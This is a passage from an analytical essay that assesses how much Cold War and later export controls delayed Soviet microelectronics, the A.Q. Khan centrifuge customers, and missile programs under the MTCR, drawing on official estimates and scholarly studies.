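Officials gave several versions of the figure. The CIA's April 1982 study described it only as "the overwhelming majority". In May, Inman told a Senate panel it was about 70 percent (*Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman*, 1982). According to a press report, *Inman Repeats Warning on Soviets, U.S. Technology*, he told the House that espionage was 70 percent of "the problem".

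| Source | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Inman, 1982 | About 70% | Militarily useful acquisitions |
| McMahon, 1982 | About 75% | Militarily significant items in Soviet hands |
| McMahon, 1984 | About 70% | The most significant military-related items |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | 60–70% | All VPK requests fully met |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | About 90% | Met requests that the Soviets judged most significant |

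None of these statements explains the calculation, but the 1985 figures suggest how an analyst could have done it. Soviet ministries reported regularly to the VPK on the technology they received, and a central office tracked requests and deliveries. With those records, an analyst could have counted the fulfilled requests, noted which agency was credited with each, and calculated the intelligence services' share.

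In a count like this, a manual and a costly machine are equal if each met one request. The intelligence services also get credit for material they collected openly, as McMahon acknowledged in his statement. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that about 90 percent of the documents the VPK program acquired were unclassified. If the count came from VPK records, it would also have left out most of the bulk purchases that equipped the chip factories.

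Most importantly, the figure is a share of what the Soviets obtained, so it doesn't measure what they failed to obtain. Suppose they acquire 100 items, 75 through intelligence services and 25 through ordinary trade. If tighter controls then cut ordinary trade to 5 items, the intelligence share rises to 94 percent, even though the Soviets get a fifth fewer items.

### How far behind were Soviet chips?

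Estimates of the Western lead differ so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

| Source | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | 2–5 years | American lead to which electronics controls contributed |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, for the mid-1970s | 10–12 years | Microelectronics |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, for 1985 | 4–6 years | Microelectronics |
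| CIA, 1985 | 7–8 years | First deliveries of the two older Ryad families |

The CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* contains another estimate, from 1983, that put Soviet technology for future military systems about five years behind in general and up to 15 years behind in some areas of computing.

Maurice Mountain's figure is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's later ones. If the microelectronics lead fell steadily from eleven years in 1975 to five in 1985, it would still have been about nine years when he wrote. He may have been thinking of military electronics in general, or the later officials may have exaggerated the 1975 lead.

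The Pentagon's figures imply that Soviet chipmaking covered sixteen years of Western progress in ten. At the midpoints of the Pentagon's ranges, Soviet chips in 1975 were like Western chips of 1964, and in 1985 they were like Western chips of 1980. Soviet industry could hardly have moved that fast with machines it designed itself, but it might have by buying whole generations of Western ones, and the Pentagon attributed the progress largely to imported equipment. If Soviet chipmakers would otherwise only have kept pace with the West, the leaks shortened the West's lead by about six years, which a tight embargo would have prevented.

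The Pentagon may have overstated the initial gap. CIA analysts who examined the circuits in the first Ryad computers thought Soviet production methods were five to seven years behind. If that was closer to the truth for the whole industry, the smuggled machines narrowed the gap only slightly. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says the Pentagon's calculation relied on the Farewell documents. These recorded what the Soviets wanted and obtained, so officials would have needed other evidence to judge how good Soviet chips were.

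A shrinking lead in chips is compatible with the CIA's 1980 forecast of a widening lag in mainframes. The chip estimate seems to describe what the best factories could make, while the mainframe forecast covered the computers people would be using. The armed forces also had first choice of the chips, and weapons were less demanding than mainframes. The Soviets preferred simple weapons, which the CIA thought had probably not strained the country's computing ability, at least until the 1980s.

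The Pentagon's 1985 report also predicted that the gap would widen again, because copying the newest chips would require Soviet engineers to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, work out how they fitted together and master a more complicated manufacturing process. In 1988 the Pentagon still saw a "sizable advantage" for the United States in microelectronics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*.

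### Bearings and propellers

A chip industry needs thousands of machines, but for some military parts a handful is enough. In the 1970s the Nixon administration let Bryant Grinder, an American company, sell the Soviets machines for making the small, precise bearings used in missile guidance. The CIA judged in a 1982 study that a few of these machines would have been enough for the missile designers, and that other countries sold slower versions. The Soviets could probably also have used their own machines and thrown away most of the bearings. Refusing the sale would have slowed the Soviets, but they would still have had bearings.

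The most notorious sale came in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied computer-controlled milling machines that ended up in a Leningrad shipyard, where they shaped submarine propellers. Toshiba had turned the Soviets down before, but agreed to sell after learning that French firms were supplying them with similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules.

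Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* points out that the sellers used a direct route. Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not control, and Norway's listed its share as spare parts for a civilian plant. Between 1982 and 1984, the suppliers also updated and adjusted the software at the Soviet site. The milling machines fit Bucy's definition of keystone equipment, and the visits gave the shipyard continuing help in using them, so CoCom had failed to withhold either the hardware or the know-how.

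More accurately shaped propellers are quieter, which makes submarines harder to detect. When the sale came to light in 1987, American officials blamed it for a new generation of quieter Soviet submarines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* even calls these submarines untrackable by NATO's sensors at the time. Washington imposed sanctions on both suppliers, including an import ban. Galeev and Sastry consider this the only smuggling case that provoked a strong American response. They attribute that response partly to Washington's existing worries about Japanese competition.

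Skeptics replied that the quieting had begun earlier. The Victor III submarines, which entered service in the late 1970s, were already quieter than their predecessors, and the Walker spy ring in the US Navy had alerted Moscow to how easily the Americans could follow its submarines. The Pentagon's 1985 report, written before the Toshiba affair became public, supports them. Its list of Soviet acquisitions from the late 1970s and early 1980s includes an instrument for analyzing sound that the GRU obtained for submarine quieting.

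So the Soviets were probably working on quieter submarines before the Toshiba machines could have made much difference. Engines and pumps also make noise, which a better propeller doesn't reduce. The French machines may also have helped. Toshiba and Kongsberg very likely made good propellers easier to produce, but the Soviet Union would have had quieter submarines without them, perhaps some years later.

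### Why imported equipment did not spread

The Leningrad shipyard had some of the best conditions in the Soviet Union for using a foreign machine. It made a few large parts for a customer with first claim on resources, and the suppliers came to help. A whole industry could benefit only if other factories copied the process, which they seldom did.

The chemical industry had the same trouble and stayed dependent on Western plants, which it could buy legally. One reason was that production quotas made its managers wary of new processes. Another was the lack of reward for taking the risk. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that the economist Philip Hanson saw "no counterpart" in Soviet enterprises to a Western firm's chance of making a fortune from a new process. Planners decided which technology a factory should adopt, rather than customers or competitors. Factories also had few direct links with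 other industries, which made it hard to find suppliers for an unfamiliar process.

Slow copying was especially damaging in chipmaking. The historian Chris Miller argues that by the time Soviet engineers had fully reproduced a Western-style plant, the West had moved on to newer technology. The factories then needed newer Western machines, which gave CoCom another chance to block their export.

Soviet organizations also competed with each other for the equipment that got through the embargo. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee were all pursuing the same IBM computer. Buyers often outbid one another, and ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines. Galeev and Sastry see this as waste, and much of it surely was. But McMahon thought the Soviets wanted several channels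 so that no weapons ministry would depend on just one, and asking two agencies for the same computer might be sensible if either could fail.

The weapons industries did make better use of imports, because the VPK required them to report on their progress. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from Western technology in the early 1980s. In some cases, the technology cut two or three years from the time needed to produce a more advanced weapon. These numbers came largely from Soviet managers, who had a motive to exaggerate, as the Pentagon admitted.

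The main attempt to estimate what the embargo cost the Soviets was a 1985 study for the Pentagon. It looked at 79 cases, mostly exports to the Soviet bloc that the United States had refused, and estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviets between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years. The National Academies panel objected that the study had not checked whether the Soviets got the same technology elsewhere, or whether they could have made use of it.

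## Drawings, parts and the A.Q. Khan centrifuge network

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter uranium atoms that bombs and most reactors need from the slightly heavier ones. Each machine separates the atoms only a little, so enrichment plants connect many machines in groups called cascades.

From the mid-1970s until 2003, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan acquired centrifuge technology for his own country and then sold it to others. His customers had far less industry than the Soviet Union and received different combinations of drawings, parts and technical help. Their results give some idea of which of these a weak program needs most, although much about Khan's sales is still unknown.

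### What Khan took from the Netherlands

Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a British, German and Dutch consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. India's 1974 nuclear test prompted him to copy centrifuge blueprints for Pakistan, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). He also took information about the companies that supplied parts, and later used his European contacts to equip a Pakistani enrichment plant.

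The supplier information may have been more useful than the blueprints. A country that cannot make a part gains little from a drawing of it, but it can try to order the part if it knows who makes it. This know-how was useful only while somebody would sell the hardware, so it would not have helped Khan if European governments had stopped the sales.

Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. By his own later account, his laboratory first enriched a small amount of uranium in April 1978, and Pakistan had weapons-grade uranium by the early 1980s. That seems fast for a country with little advanced industry, and the theft is the obvious explanation.

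Scott Kemp of MIT thinks the theft probably slowed Pakistan down. In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), he writes that the stolen drawings showed an advanced machine that was hard to make, and lacked important manufacturing specifications. Pakistan's engineers had to make so many compromises that their version performed worse than the machines countries usually develop by themselves.

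Kemp relies partly on statements by people who led the program. Pakistan's nuclear scientists were bitter rivals, so some of them may have wanted to play down Khan's contribution. But the makers of Ryad's chips had similar trouble with American circuit diagrams, which lends some support to Kemp's account.

### Staying ahead of the export lists

Pakistan's buyers often didn't need to break the law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no dual-use list until 1992, about a decade after Pakistan had its enriched uranium. Fitzpatrick, who edited *Nuclear Black Markets*, a 2007 study of Khan's and other networks, said that much of the trade was not explicitly illegal and exploited loopholes in national regulations.

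Buyers also deceived suppliers. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* describes front companies and false certificates, and how easily a trader could disguise the purpose of goods that also had civilian uses. Canadian, Dutch, Swiss, British and especially German engineers helped Pakistan or its later customers, so buyers could get advice as well as parts from countries that officially opposed the program.

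As controls tightened, the network began making parts in countries that enforced them less strictly. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) describes about half a dozen workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. The workshops imported metals, equipment and small parts, made components, and shipped them to Dubai with false papers. The network repackaged them there and sent them to Libya. One Malaysian factory, whose owners seem not to have known what they were making, produced 15 percent of the components for Libya.

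An export official looking for centrifuges would have seen only metal being shipped to an engineering firm. A review in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* quotes the conclusion of *Nuclear Black Markets* that tighter controls on transfers between states had led private suppliers to emerge as an additional source. On that account, the controls worked well enough to change who sold the technology but did not stop the sales.

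### What Khan's customers received

Khan's organization began as Pakistan's purchasing network and slowly became an exporter too. In the late 1980s he published technical articles that may also have been advertisements, and between 1997 and 2003 he visited 18 countries. Laufer (2005), who compiled a chronology of the Khan affair, warned that no investigator knew exactly what he had done. Pakistan arrested Khan in February 2004, but in 2005 it let the International Atomic Energy Agency question him only in writing.

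**Iran** got its first blueprints and components in 1987. In the mid-1990s the network sent it 500 centrifuges, some of them retired from Pakistan's own program. Iran has acknowledged running a few small enrichment tests in 1999 and 2002. It began testing its first complete cascade in April 2006, nineteen years after the first delivery. Diplomacy accounts for some of that time, because Iran suspended its enrichment work from November 2003 to January 2006.

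That still leaves about seventeen years. Iran had drawings and hundreds of machines by the mid-1990s, so the main obstacle was probably the practical know-how to build reliable machines and run them together. Kemp adds that the drawings Khan sold were incomplete and showed the same troublesome design that Pakistan had started with. Parts were also a bottleneck. Foreign governments learned of the program early and used what they knew to obstruct its purchases.

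**Libya** ordered much more. Albright and Hinderstein report that it wanted a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which meant about a million components, and a workshop to make replacements. Khan was offering a turnkey factory, the top item in the Bucy ranking. The network also promised continuing technical help and supplied documents on how to build a weapon.

He never delivered it. In October 2003 Western governments seized centrifuge components aboard the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. Libya soon gave up its weapons program in return for relief from sanctions and better relations with the West. A South African company working for the network had also tried and failed to make one of the centrifuge's most sensitive parts.

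Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya could have assembled the plant in another four or five years. Libya's record suggests that this was optimistic, because its program had produced no working plant in the roughly 16 years before Western intelligence detected it. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the hard part for a state today is knowing how to run a research and development program, and named Libya as a country whose institutions seem to have held it back. Foreign experts might have made up for that weakness, but the seizure came before this could be tested.

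**North Korea** is the least certain case. Albright and Hinderstein found strong evidence that it had received designs, a few sample centrifuges and lists of possible suppliers. In *NONPROLIFERATION*, Robert Nelson of the Council on Foreign Relations said Pakistan had traded nuclear technology for North Korean missile technology. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) described such clandestine exchanges as rings whose members supported one another's programs. Neither side in such an exchange needs to buy from the countries that wrote the export lists.

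In 2008, Wood and colleagues wrote that no evidence of a North Korean enrichment plant had emerged. North Korea revealed one in 2010. Outsiders had seen it buy several materials for centrifuges before then, so it still needed some imports, but nobody outside the country knows which purchases or visits mattered most.

Iraq is a useful comparison because it turned Khan down. He offered help in late 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and Iraqi officials suspected a sting. Iraq's centrifuge program had begun in 1987 with an old, unclassified American design. By early 1988, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, the Iraqis were having many problems making parts and running test machines. German firms and engineers then helped them, and by January 1991 Iraq had tested a modified version of an old Urenco design.

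| Country | What it received | Result | Likely bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Drawings and parts from 1987, 500 machines in the mid-1990s | First full cascade in 2006 | Practical know-how, then parts |
| Libya | Part of an order for a complete plant, and weapon documents | No working plant | Organization and undelivered parts |
| North Korea | Probably designs, samples and supplier lists | Revealed a plant in 2010 | Unclear |
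| Iraq | German engineers' help, nothing from Khan | Tested a machine by January 1991 | Practical know-how |

Libya ordered the most from the Khan network but did not end up with a working centrifuge plant. North Korea built one after receiving, as far as anyone knows, much less, and it already had a plutonium program and the engineers to run it. This supports the idea that a country's ability to use what it buys matters more than how much it buys, though Libya also stopped before its order was complete.

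Iraq's experience supports the Bucy task force's emphasis on teaching. A published design had not been enough, and the program began to progress with help from experienced engineers. They also gave Iraq a better design, so the progress can't be attributed to their teaching alone.

### Countries that built their own

Kemp argues more broadly that most countries with centrifuges did not need someone like Khan. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), he examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, and studied what the machines require. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover.

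Secondary accounts disagree about how many countries developed centrifuges without foreign help. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency who is sympathetic to the argument, puts the number at 13 of 20 in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), which quotes Kemp's article, puts it at 14. Kemp's chapter also gives 14, and defines them as countries that, without foreign assistance, developed simple centrifuges to a level suitable for making weapons. Most of the countries in the study never built a bomb, so "suitable" refers only to what the machines could do.

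Kemp found that an unaided program took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. The American and British programs of the early 1960s each took about 15 months. Neither had more than 15 technical staff, and their engineers had modest educations and almost no relevant experience. Australia's program was the slowest, taking almost six years, but it started with three people and never had more than six.

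These figures suggest that the total work varied less than the time taken. Fifteen people working for 15 months put in about 19 person-years. Three to six people working for six years put in between 18 and 36. The CIA estimated that East Germany's copy of an IBM mainframe took at least 7,000 person-years.

A computer and a centrifuge are very different machines, and Kemp's figures leave out the larger job of building a plant. He considers that job technically easier, and notes that the British hired unskilled workers, whom he calls "milkmen", to make parts for their first pilot plant. Even so, a technology that takes thousands of engineers is much easier to deny a rival than one that takes fifteen, which helps explain why an embargo might hold back a computer industry for years but barely slow a simple centrifuge program.

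The age of the technology also matters. Kemp argues that the machines needed for a first weapon have hardly changed in half a century, while ordinary industry has improved almost everywhere. A method that required advanced workshops in 1960 may therefore require only common ones now. Chipmaking, by contrast, has kept advancing.

### How far the study reaches

All twenty countries in Kemp's study acquired centrifuges. The study would leave out any state that tried and failed, so it cannot show how likely an average state is to succeed. Many of the twenty were also rich and industrialized, including Japan, Sweden, France and West Germany. The claim about developing countries depends on Kemp's argument that industry has since improved, as well as on the historical record.

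Programs described as working "without foreign assistance" could also still draw on published research. In Kemp's account, almost all the programs that began in the 1960s and 1970s used reports that the US government had published between 1958 and 1960, based on work by Gernot Zippe, who had learned centrifuge design in the Soviet Union. Washington then tried to make the subject secret worldwide, and every Western program complied, but the basic information was already public. The fourteen countries therefore show what engineers can do once the essential knowledge is public, but they don't show that denying it earlier would have failed.

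Kemp's claim about imports is a little stronger in the article than in the chapter. The article's abstract says that states can build basic centrifuges without controllable materials, while the chapter says that such machines need "few, if any" of the specialized materials and tools that governments normally control. He argues that officials can restrict finished centrifuge parts, but cannot restrict every ordinary material and workshop tool without stopping much of the world's trade.

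Governments can add "catch-all" controls, which cover any item a seller has reason to think is going to a weapons program. These could in principle stop even a simple program. But officials first have to know about the program, and other suppliers have to agree that it is for weapons.

Kemp does not want to abolish controls. Nextgov reports that he considers them useful against more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. He also thinks they can hinder states whose institutions are already weak, such as Libya and Iraq. These are large exceptions, since Libya and Iraq were among the countries Western governments most wanted to stop.

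### What controls still accomplish

The strongest evidence against Kemp is what weapons programs bought. *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* (Albright, Stricker and Wood, 2013) reported that roughly two dozen countries had pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years, and that almost all of them "depended importantly on foreign supplies". Almost all had also benefited from another country's classified information.

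The two studies count different things. Kemp's list includes centrifuge programs in countries such as Australia and the Netherlands, which wanted fuel or a future option, whereas Albright and colleagues counted countries seeking weapons by any route. A country may also buy a part it could have made because buying is quicker, which is why Albright and colleagues expect newly industrialized countries to keep buying abroad. So the purchases show that imports were convenient, but not how long each country would have taken without them.

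Early American studies of gas centrifuges expected slow progress in poorer countries. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, one estimated that a non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt would take about eight years and would need help from a more advanced country. A more worrying study by a government contractor, also published by the Archive, found that a relatively underdeveloped country could build a small plant in secret, but would need foreign help to do it quickly.

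If both studies were right, blocking help to such a country could have delayed it by several years. Kemp would reply that these forecasts are more than half a century old. But according to Jenkins's summary, he accepts that controls make a state develop the technology itself and spend time on the problems that arise.

It is hard to find a case where anyone can measure the delay. In 1954, the United States stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil (National Security Archive, 2015). Kemp dates Brazil's own program to 1979, but the 25-year gap is not a good estimate of the delay the ban caused, because the German machines would have taken many years to produce enough uranium for a bomb and Brazil might have done little with them.

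Controls can also expose a program by making it buy in secret. American intelligence had at least partly penetrated Khan's network by 2000, and most of what it knew about Libya's program concerned purchases. Western governments had detected Iran's program by January 1991, within six years of its start. By contrast, the Soviet Union opened a centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only after the Soviet collapse, some 34 years later. China's program, which began in 1961, also stayed hidden for decades.

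Albright and colleagues therefore want governments to make more use of watch lists, which alert them when somebody orders a suspicious combination of goods. Kemp concludes from the same history that if governments shut down the black market completely, the next state may build everything at home, where foreign intelligence is much less likely to notice. Governments could gain more from closely watching a leaky market than from closing it.

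This works only if somebody acts on the warnings. Western intelligence suspected Pakistani help to Iran by the early 1990s, but Albright and Hinderstein say governments did little to stop it. The network kept selling for another decade.

Dalton (2026) judges American nonproliferation efforts to have been "remarkably effective". Those efforts include alliances, treaties and domestic laws as well as export controls, so this verdict doesn't show how much the controls contributed. Two of Dalton's examples are Italy and Sweden, which considered building bombs and then dropped the idea. Both are also on Kemp's list of countries that developed centrifuges, so a lack of enrichment technology probably wasn't what stopped them.

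### Does foreign help speed a program up?

Political scientists disagree about whether outside help makes much difference. Matthew Kroenig and David Albright presented books on nuclear suppliers at a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event. According to the event summary, countries seeking weapons rarely build their programs alone. Kroenig was especially worried about help from other states, which have more resources and expertise than smugglers and can undermine export controls.

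Kemp reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about centrifuges. He thinks the programs in China, Pakistan, India, Iran, South Africa and Brazil were already successful or almost certainly would have been without help. In his view, only South Africa and Iraq received help that was technically sound and came early enough to bring a useful capability closer. Both got it from experienced German engineers, not from Khan. Albright and Hinderstein, however, think it unlikely that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without Khan's network.

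Iran's nineteen years fit both explanations. Kemp can argue that bad drawings sent Iranian engineers down the wrong path, while Albright and Hinderstein can reply that Iran would have taken even longer without help. The second explanation seems a little more likely for the machines than for the drawings, since engineers can examine and run a working centrifuge even if its paperwork is incomplete.

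There are too few centrifuge programs for a fair test of whether foreign help speeds or slows development. Such a test would compare countries with similar industries and similar enemies, only some of which received help. Unaided programs took about two years on average to develop a machine for mass production, while Iran and Libya had help and spent far longer. The help may not have caused the difference, because struggling programs are more likely to look for help, and most of the unaided programs in Kemp's study did not have to work around hostile governments.

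*Supply to Deny*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, reports that recent statistical studies have found that many forms of nuclear assistance increase the odds that a recipient pursues nuclear weapons. This finding concerns whether a state starts a program, which doesn't determine how fast the program moves. States that already want a weapon may also be more eager to accept assistance.

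*Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* uses a mathematical model to explain why governments offer technical help to countries that might want a nuclear weapon. In the model, assistance shortens the time to a weapon, but it also reveals how competent the recipient is, so the donor can judge how much to offer in return for restraint. Because the model assumes that assistance speeds up a program, its results cannot be used as evidence for that effect.

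*Supply to Deny* argues that the focus on risky assistance has obscured how nuclear supply also helped nonproliferation. The history of enriched fuel gives this some support. Several countries began centrifuge programs because they did not want to depend on the United States or the Soviet Union for reactor fuel. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders for enriched uranium because it feared it could not meet demand, and Kemp writes that this made self-sufficiency seem more important. The United States had not meant to deny anyone fuel, but it gave its customers another reason to build centrifuges.

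## Missile technology controls and what they delayed

A state with enough enriched uranium for a bomb still needs a way to deliver the weapon. Since 1987 the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has tried to keep long-range missiles from states that might arm them with nuclear weapons. Its members agree to withhold missiles, parts and technical knowledge, and their strictest rule concerns missile factories.

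### How the regime works

In the late 1970s Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India were all developing rockets with parts, know-how and manufacturing technology from a few industrial countries. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) quotes a warning from the US arms control agency that a buyer could collect American missile technology "component by component" under ordinary commercial licenses. President Reagan ordered a policy to stop this in 1982, and the G-7 countries negotiated the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in secret between 1983 and 1987.

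The tightest controls apply to any rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explained that a fairly crude nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kilograms and that 300 kilometers is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where a country might use one (quoted in Spector, 2018, *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*).

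A missile flies farther with a lighter load, so its advertised range alone does not show whether it crosses the threshold. China advertised a range of 280 kilometers for its M-11 missile. American officials replied that with a lighter warhead it could fly more than 300 kilometers and still carry more than 500 kilograms. China accepted this way of measuring a missile's capability in 1994.

| Items | Rule |
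|---|---|
| Category I: missiles, space rockets and drones above the threshold, and their main subsystems | "Strong presumption" of denial |
| Category I: factories for making them | No exports |
| Category II: less capable missiles and drones, and parts, materials and equipment that often have civilian uses | Case-by-case review |

Both categories cover know-how, including design and production technology, as well as equipment. The ban on exporting factories fits the advice of Bucy's task force, which ranked turnkey factories as the most effective way to transfer technology.

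Space rockets are on the list because they use almost the same technology as ballistic missiles. The other G-7 countries took about 18 months to accept this. Manned aircraft are exempt, although they can also carry nuclear weapons. A Reagan administration official said in 1987 that there was "no feasible way" to impose similar controls on an established trade worth tens of billions of dollars a year. China, which was selling missiles while the United States sold aircraft, called the exemption a double standard.

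After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological weapons. The members then extended the presumption of denial to missiles of any size that they believed a buyer wanted for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

*The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022), a report for the Swedish institute SIPRI, describes the regime's guidelines as politically but not legally binding. Each government decides alone whether to approve a sale. The regime has no inspectors or penalties, and its members make joint decisions by consensus. In 1990, however, the US Congress required sanctions on American and foreign companies that traded in prohibited items.

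### Condor II: an embargo on a project short of money

Argentina said its Condor II rocket was for launching satellites, but in July 1988 American intelligence revealed that the project was meant to supply Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each, with a range of 800 to 1,000 kilometers.

Condor II depended on Western Europe for technology and expertise. Many of the suppliers were in countries that had just joined the MTCR, and others were in Sweden and Switzerland, which had not. The regime therefore did not withhold much for about its first year. Members made the project a priority at their first policy meeting, in September 1988, and the United States pressed West Germany and Italy to improve their export controls. Argentina announced the end of the project in 1990.

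Bowen attributes the decision largely to the embargo and American diplomatic pressure. But Argentina's circumstances had also changed. Carlos Menem became president in July 1989, during hyperinflation, and wanted better relations with the United States. Egypt had pulled out by then or did so soon afterward, and Iraq came under a United Nations embargo after invading Kuwait in August 1990. American officials also told Argentina that a space rocket would not pay for itself, an argument they used successfully with Taiwan and South Korea.

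The embargo probably made Condor II slower and more expensive, which mattered a great deal to a bankrupt government. It seems less likely that the embargo would have ended the project without Menem. North Korea was poorer than Argentina and faced a tighter embargo, but it kept building missiles because its leaders wanted them more than good relations with Washington. Spector counts Condor II among the MTCR's successes but acknowledges that outside events helped in virtually all of them. He thinks the regime gave diplomats an agreed standard to press for when a new government or a financial crisis created an opening.

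### India: the engines without the factory

In June 1990 the Soviet Union promised to follow the MTCR guidelines. About five months later, its space officials agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn very cold liquid fuel, and the technology to produce them. The United States considered this a violation and in May 1992 imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian space organizations. It also made ending the deal a condition for Russia to enter the commercial launch market and take part in the International Space Station.

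Russia gave way in mid-1993 and agreed to deliver the engines to India without the production technology. The United States had concentrated on denying the know-how and accepted delivery of the hardware. This was less than the guidelines recommend, because rocket engines are themselves Category I items.

Russia eventually supplied seven engines, and India first flew one in April 2001 on its new GSLV rocket. An Indian-built engine failed on its first flight in April 2010. Another succeeded on January 5, 2014, more than twenty years after Russia agreed to withhold the technology.

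Denial cannot explain all of those years. Even with Russian instructors, India would have needed time to learn to make the engines. It also had Russian engines to use in the meantime, so building its own was less urgent. In 1994 Indian police arrested Nambi Narayanan, who was leading the cryogenic engine work, on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false.

The denial was also incomplete. Speier told a Senate panel in 1997 that Russia had kept transferring engine technology after promising to stop, and that 60 to 80 percent of the planned transfer had reportedly taken place. If that is right, India got most of what it had paid for and still took two decades. Either the missing part was the hardest to work out, or Indian engineers had to learn most of the technology through practice anyway.

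If full Russian help would have produced a working Indian engine in eight to fifteen years, denial would explain roughly five to twelve of the twenty years. Both ranges are guesses, but it seems plausible that denial caused about half the gap. The delay mainly kept India dependent on Russia, since India could still launch satellites with the engines it had bought.

The effect on Indian missiles is less clear. India had a record of moving technology from its space program to its military, and Bowen thought India's missile program would have been much further along by 1997 without the embargo. But the long-range Agni missiles use a different kind of fuel from the cryogenic engines, and India first tested one in 1989, before the Russian deal. By 2018 it had tested a missile with a range of 3,500 to 5,000 kilometers. The MTCR delay with the clearest dates was therefore to a space engine, and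 it is weak evidence of how long the regime held back the weapons it was meant to stop.

### North Korea: imports, copies and engineers

North Korea reportedly obtained its first Scuds, which are Soviet short-range missiles, from Egypt around 1980. In the usual account, its engineers took them apart and tested their own copies in 1984, and the country soon began exporting them. By the early 1990s North Korea was selling Scuds to Iran and Syria, along with the technology to produce them. American sanctions made little difference, because North Korea had almost no trade with the West to lose and badly needed the income.

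MTCR members withheld nearly everything on their lists from North Korea. Foreigners still helped the country, but nobody outside it knows how much. Markus Schiller, a German rocket engineer, argued in a 2012 study for RAND that the usual account overstates how much North Korean engineers did themselves. Because they had tested their missiles so rarely, he thought the missiles, or their main parts, had probably come from the Soviet Union or Russia.

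Some Russian missile specialists may also have reached North Korea. In 1992 Russian officials stopped a group that was about to fly there. In 2017 Michael Elleman of the International Institute for Strategic Studies argued that North Korea's newest long-range missiles used a Soviet-designed engine, probably smuggled from Russia or Ukraine. American intelligence officials disagreed, telling reporters that North Korea could make such engines itself.

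Imports, domestic production and foreign engineers probably mattered most at different times. The imported Scuds gave North Korea something to copy and sell. Schiller's point about testing is persuasive for the years he studied, when missiles appeared with few signs of the failures common in new designs, but less so for later years. North Korea tested far more often after 2012 and failed often, including in most of its 2016 tests of the Musudan missile, which suggests that its engineers were by then doing much of the development themselves. The role of foreign engineers is the hardest to judge, because people can carry expertise across borders without any cargo for customs officers to seize.

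North Korea also had partners outside the missile control regime. Spector reports that it worked secretly with Iran, largely outside export controls. Iran's Khorramshahr missile probably derives from the Musudan, which has Soviet origins. Chinese companies kept selling missile-related goods to North Korea and Iran despite China's repeated promises to stop. American officials mostly attributed these sales to weak enforcement in a huge economy and hesitated to call them deliberate policy.

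In 2017 North Korea tested missiles with enough range to reach the western United States, 33 years after it tested its copies of the Soviet Scud. China also started by copying a Soviet missile, and took about 20 years to get from its first copy in 1960 to the full-range flight of an intercontinental missile in 1980. Export controls explain at most part of the 13-year difference, since there were other causes, such as North Korea's much smaller economy and its famine in the 1990s.

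### South Korea: help in return for limits

South Korea tested its first ballistic missile in 1978. The next year, eight years before the MTCR existed, it promised the United States not to develop missiles with a range of more than 180 kilometers. In return, it got American components and technology for its program.

The United States was therefore supplying the technology but not allowing South Korea to use it for longer-range missiles. If South Korea built them anyway, it risked losing that supply, and possibly the goodwill of the ally that defended it. This gave the United States more influence than refusing to sell would have, and let it learn more about the program. American officials were reluctant to end the arrangement in the 1990s partly because they wanted to keep monitoring the program.

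The limit on South Korea's missiles rose whenever South Korea and the United States agreed to raise it. In 2001 South Korea joined the MTCR and accepted a limit of 300 kilometers and 500 kilograms, the regime's threshold. According to Brockmann and colleagues, the two allies raised the range to 800 kilometers in 2012, loosened the terms again in 2017 and 2020, and dropped them in May 2021. The MTCR's guidelines did not require any of these changes, since the guidelines govern exports and leave members free to build missiles at home.

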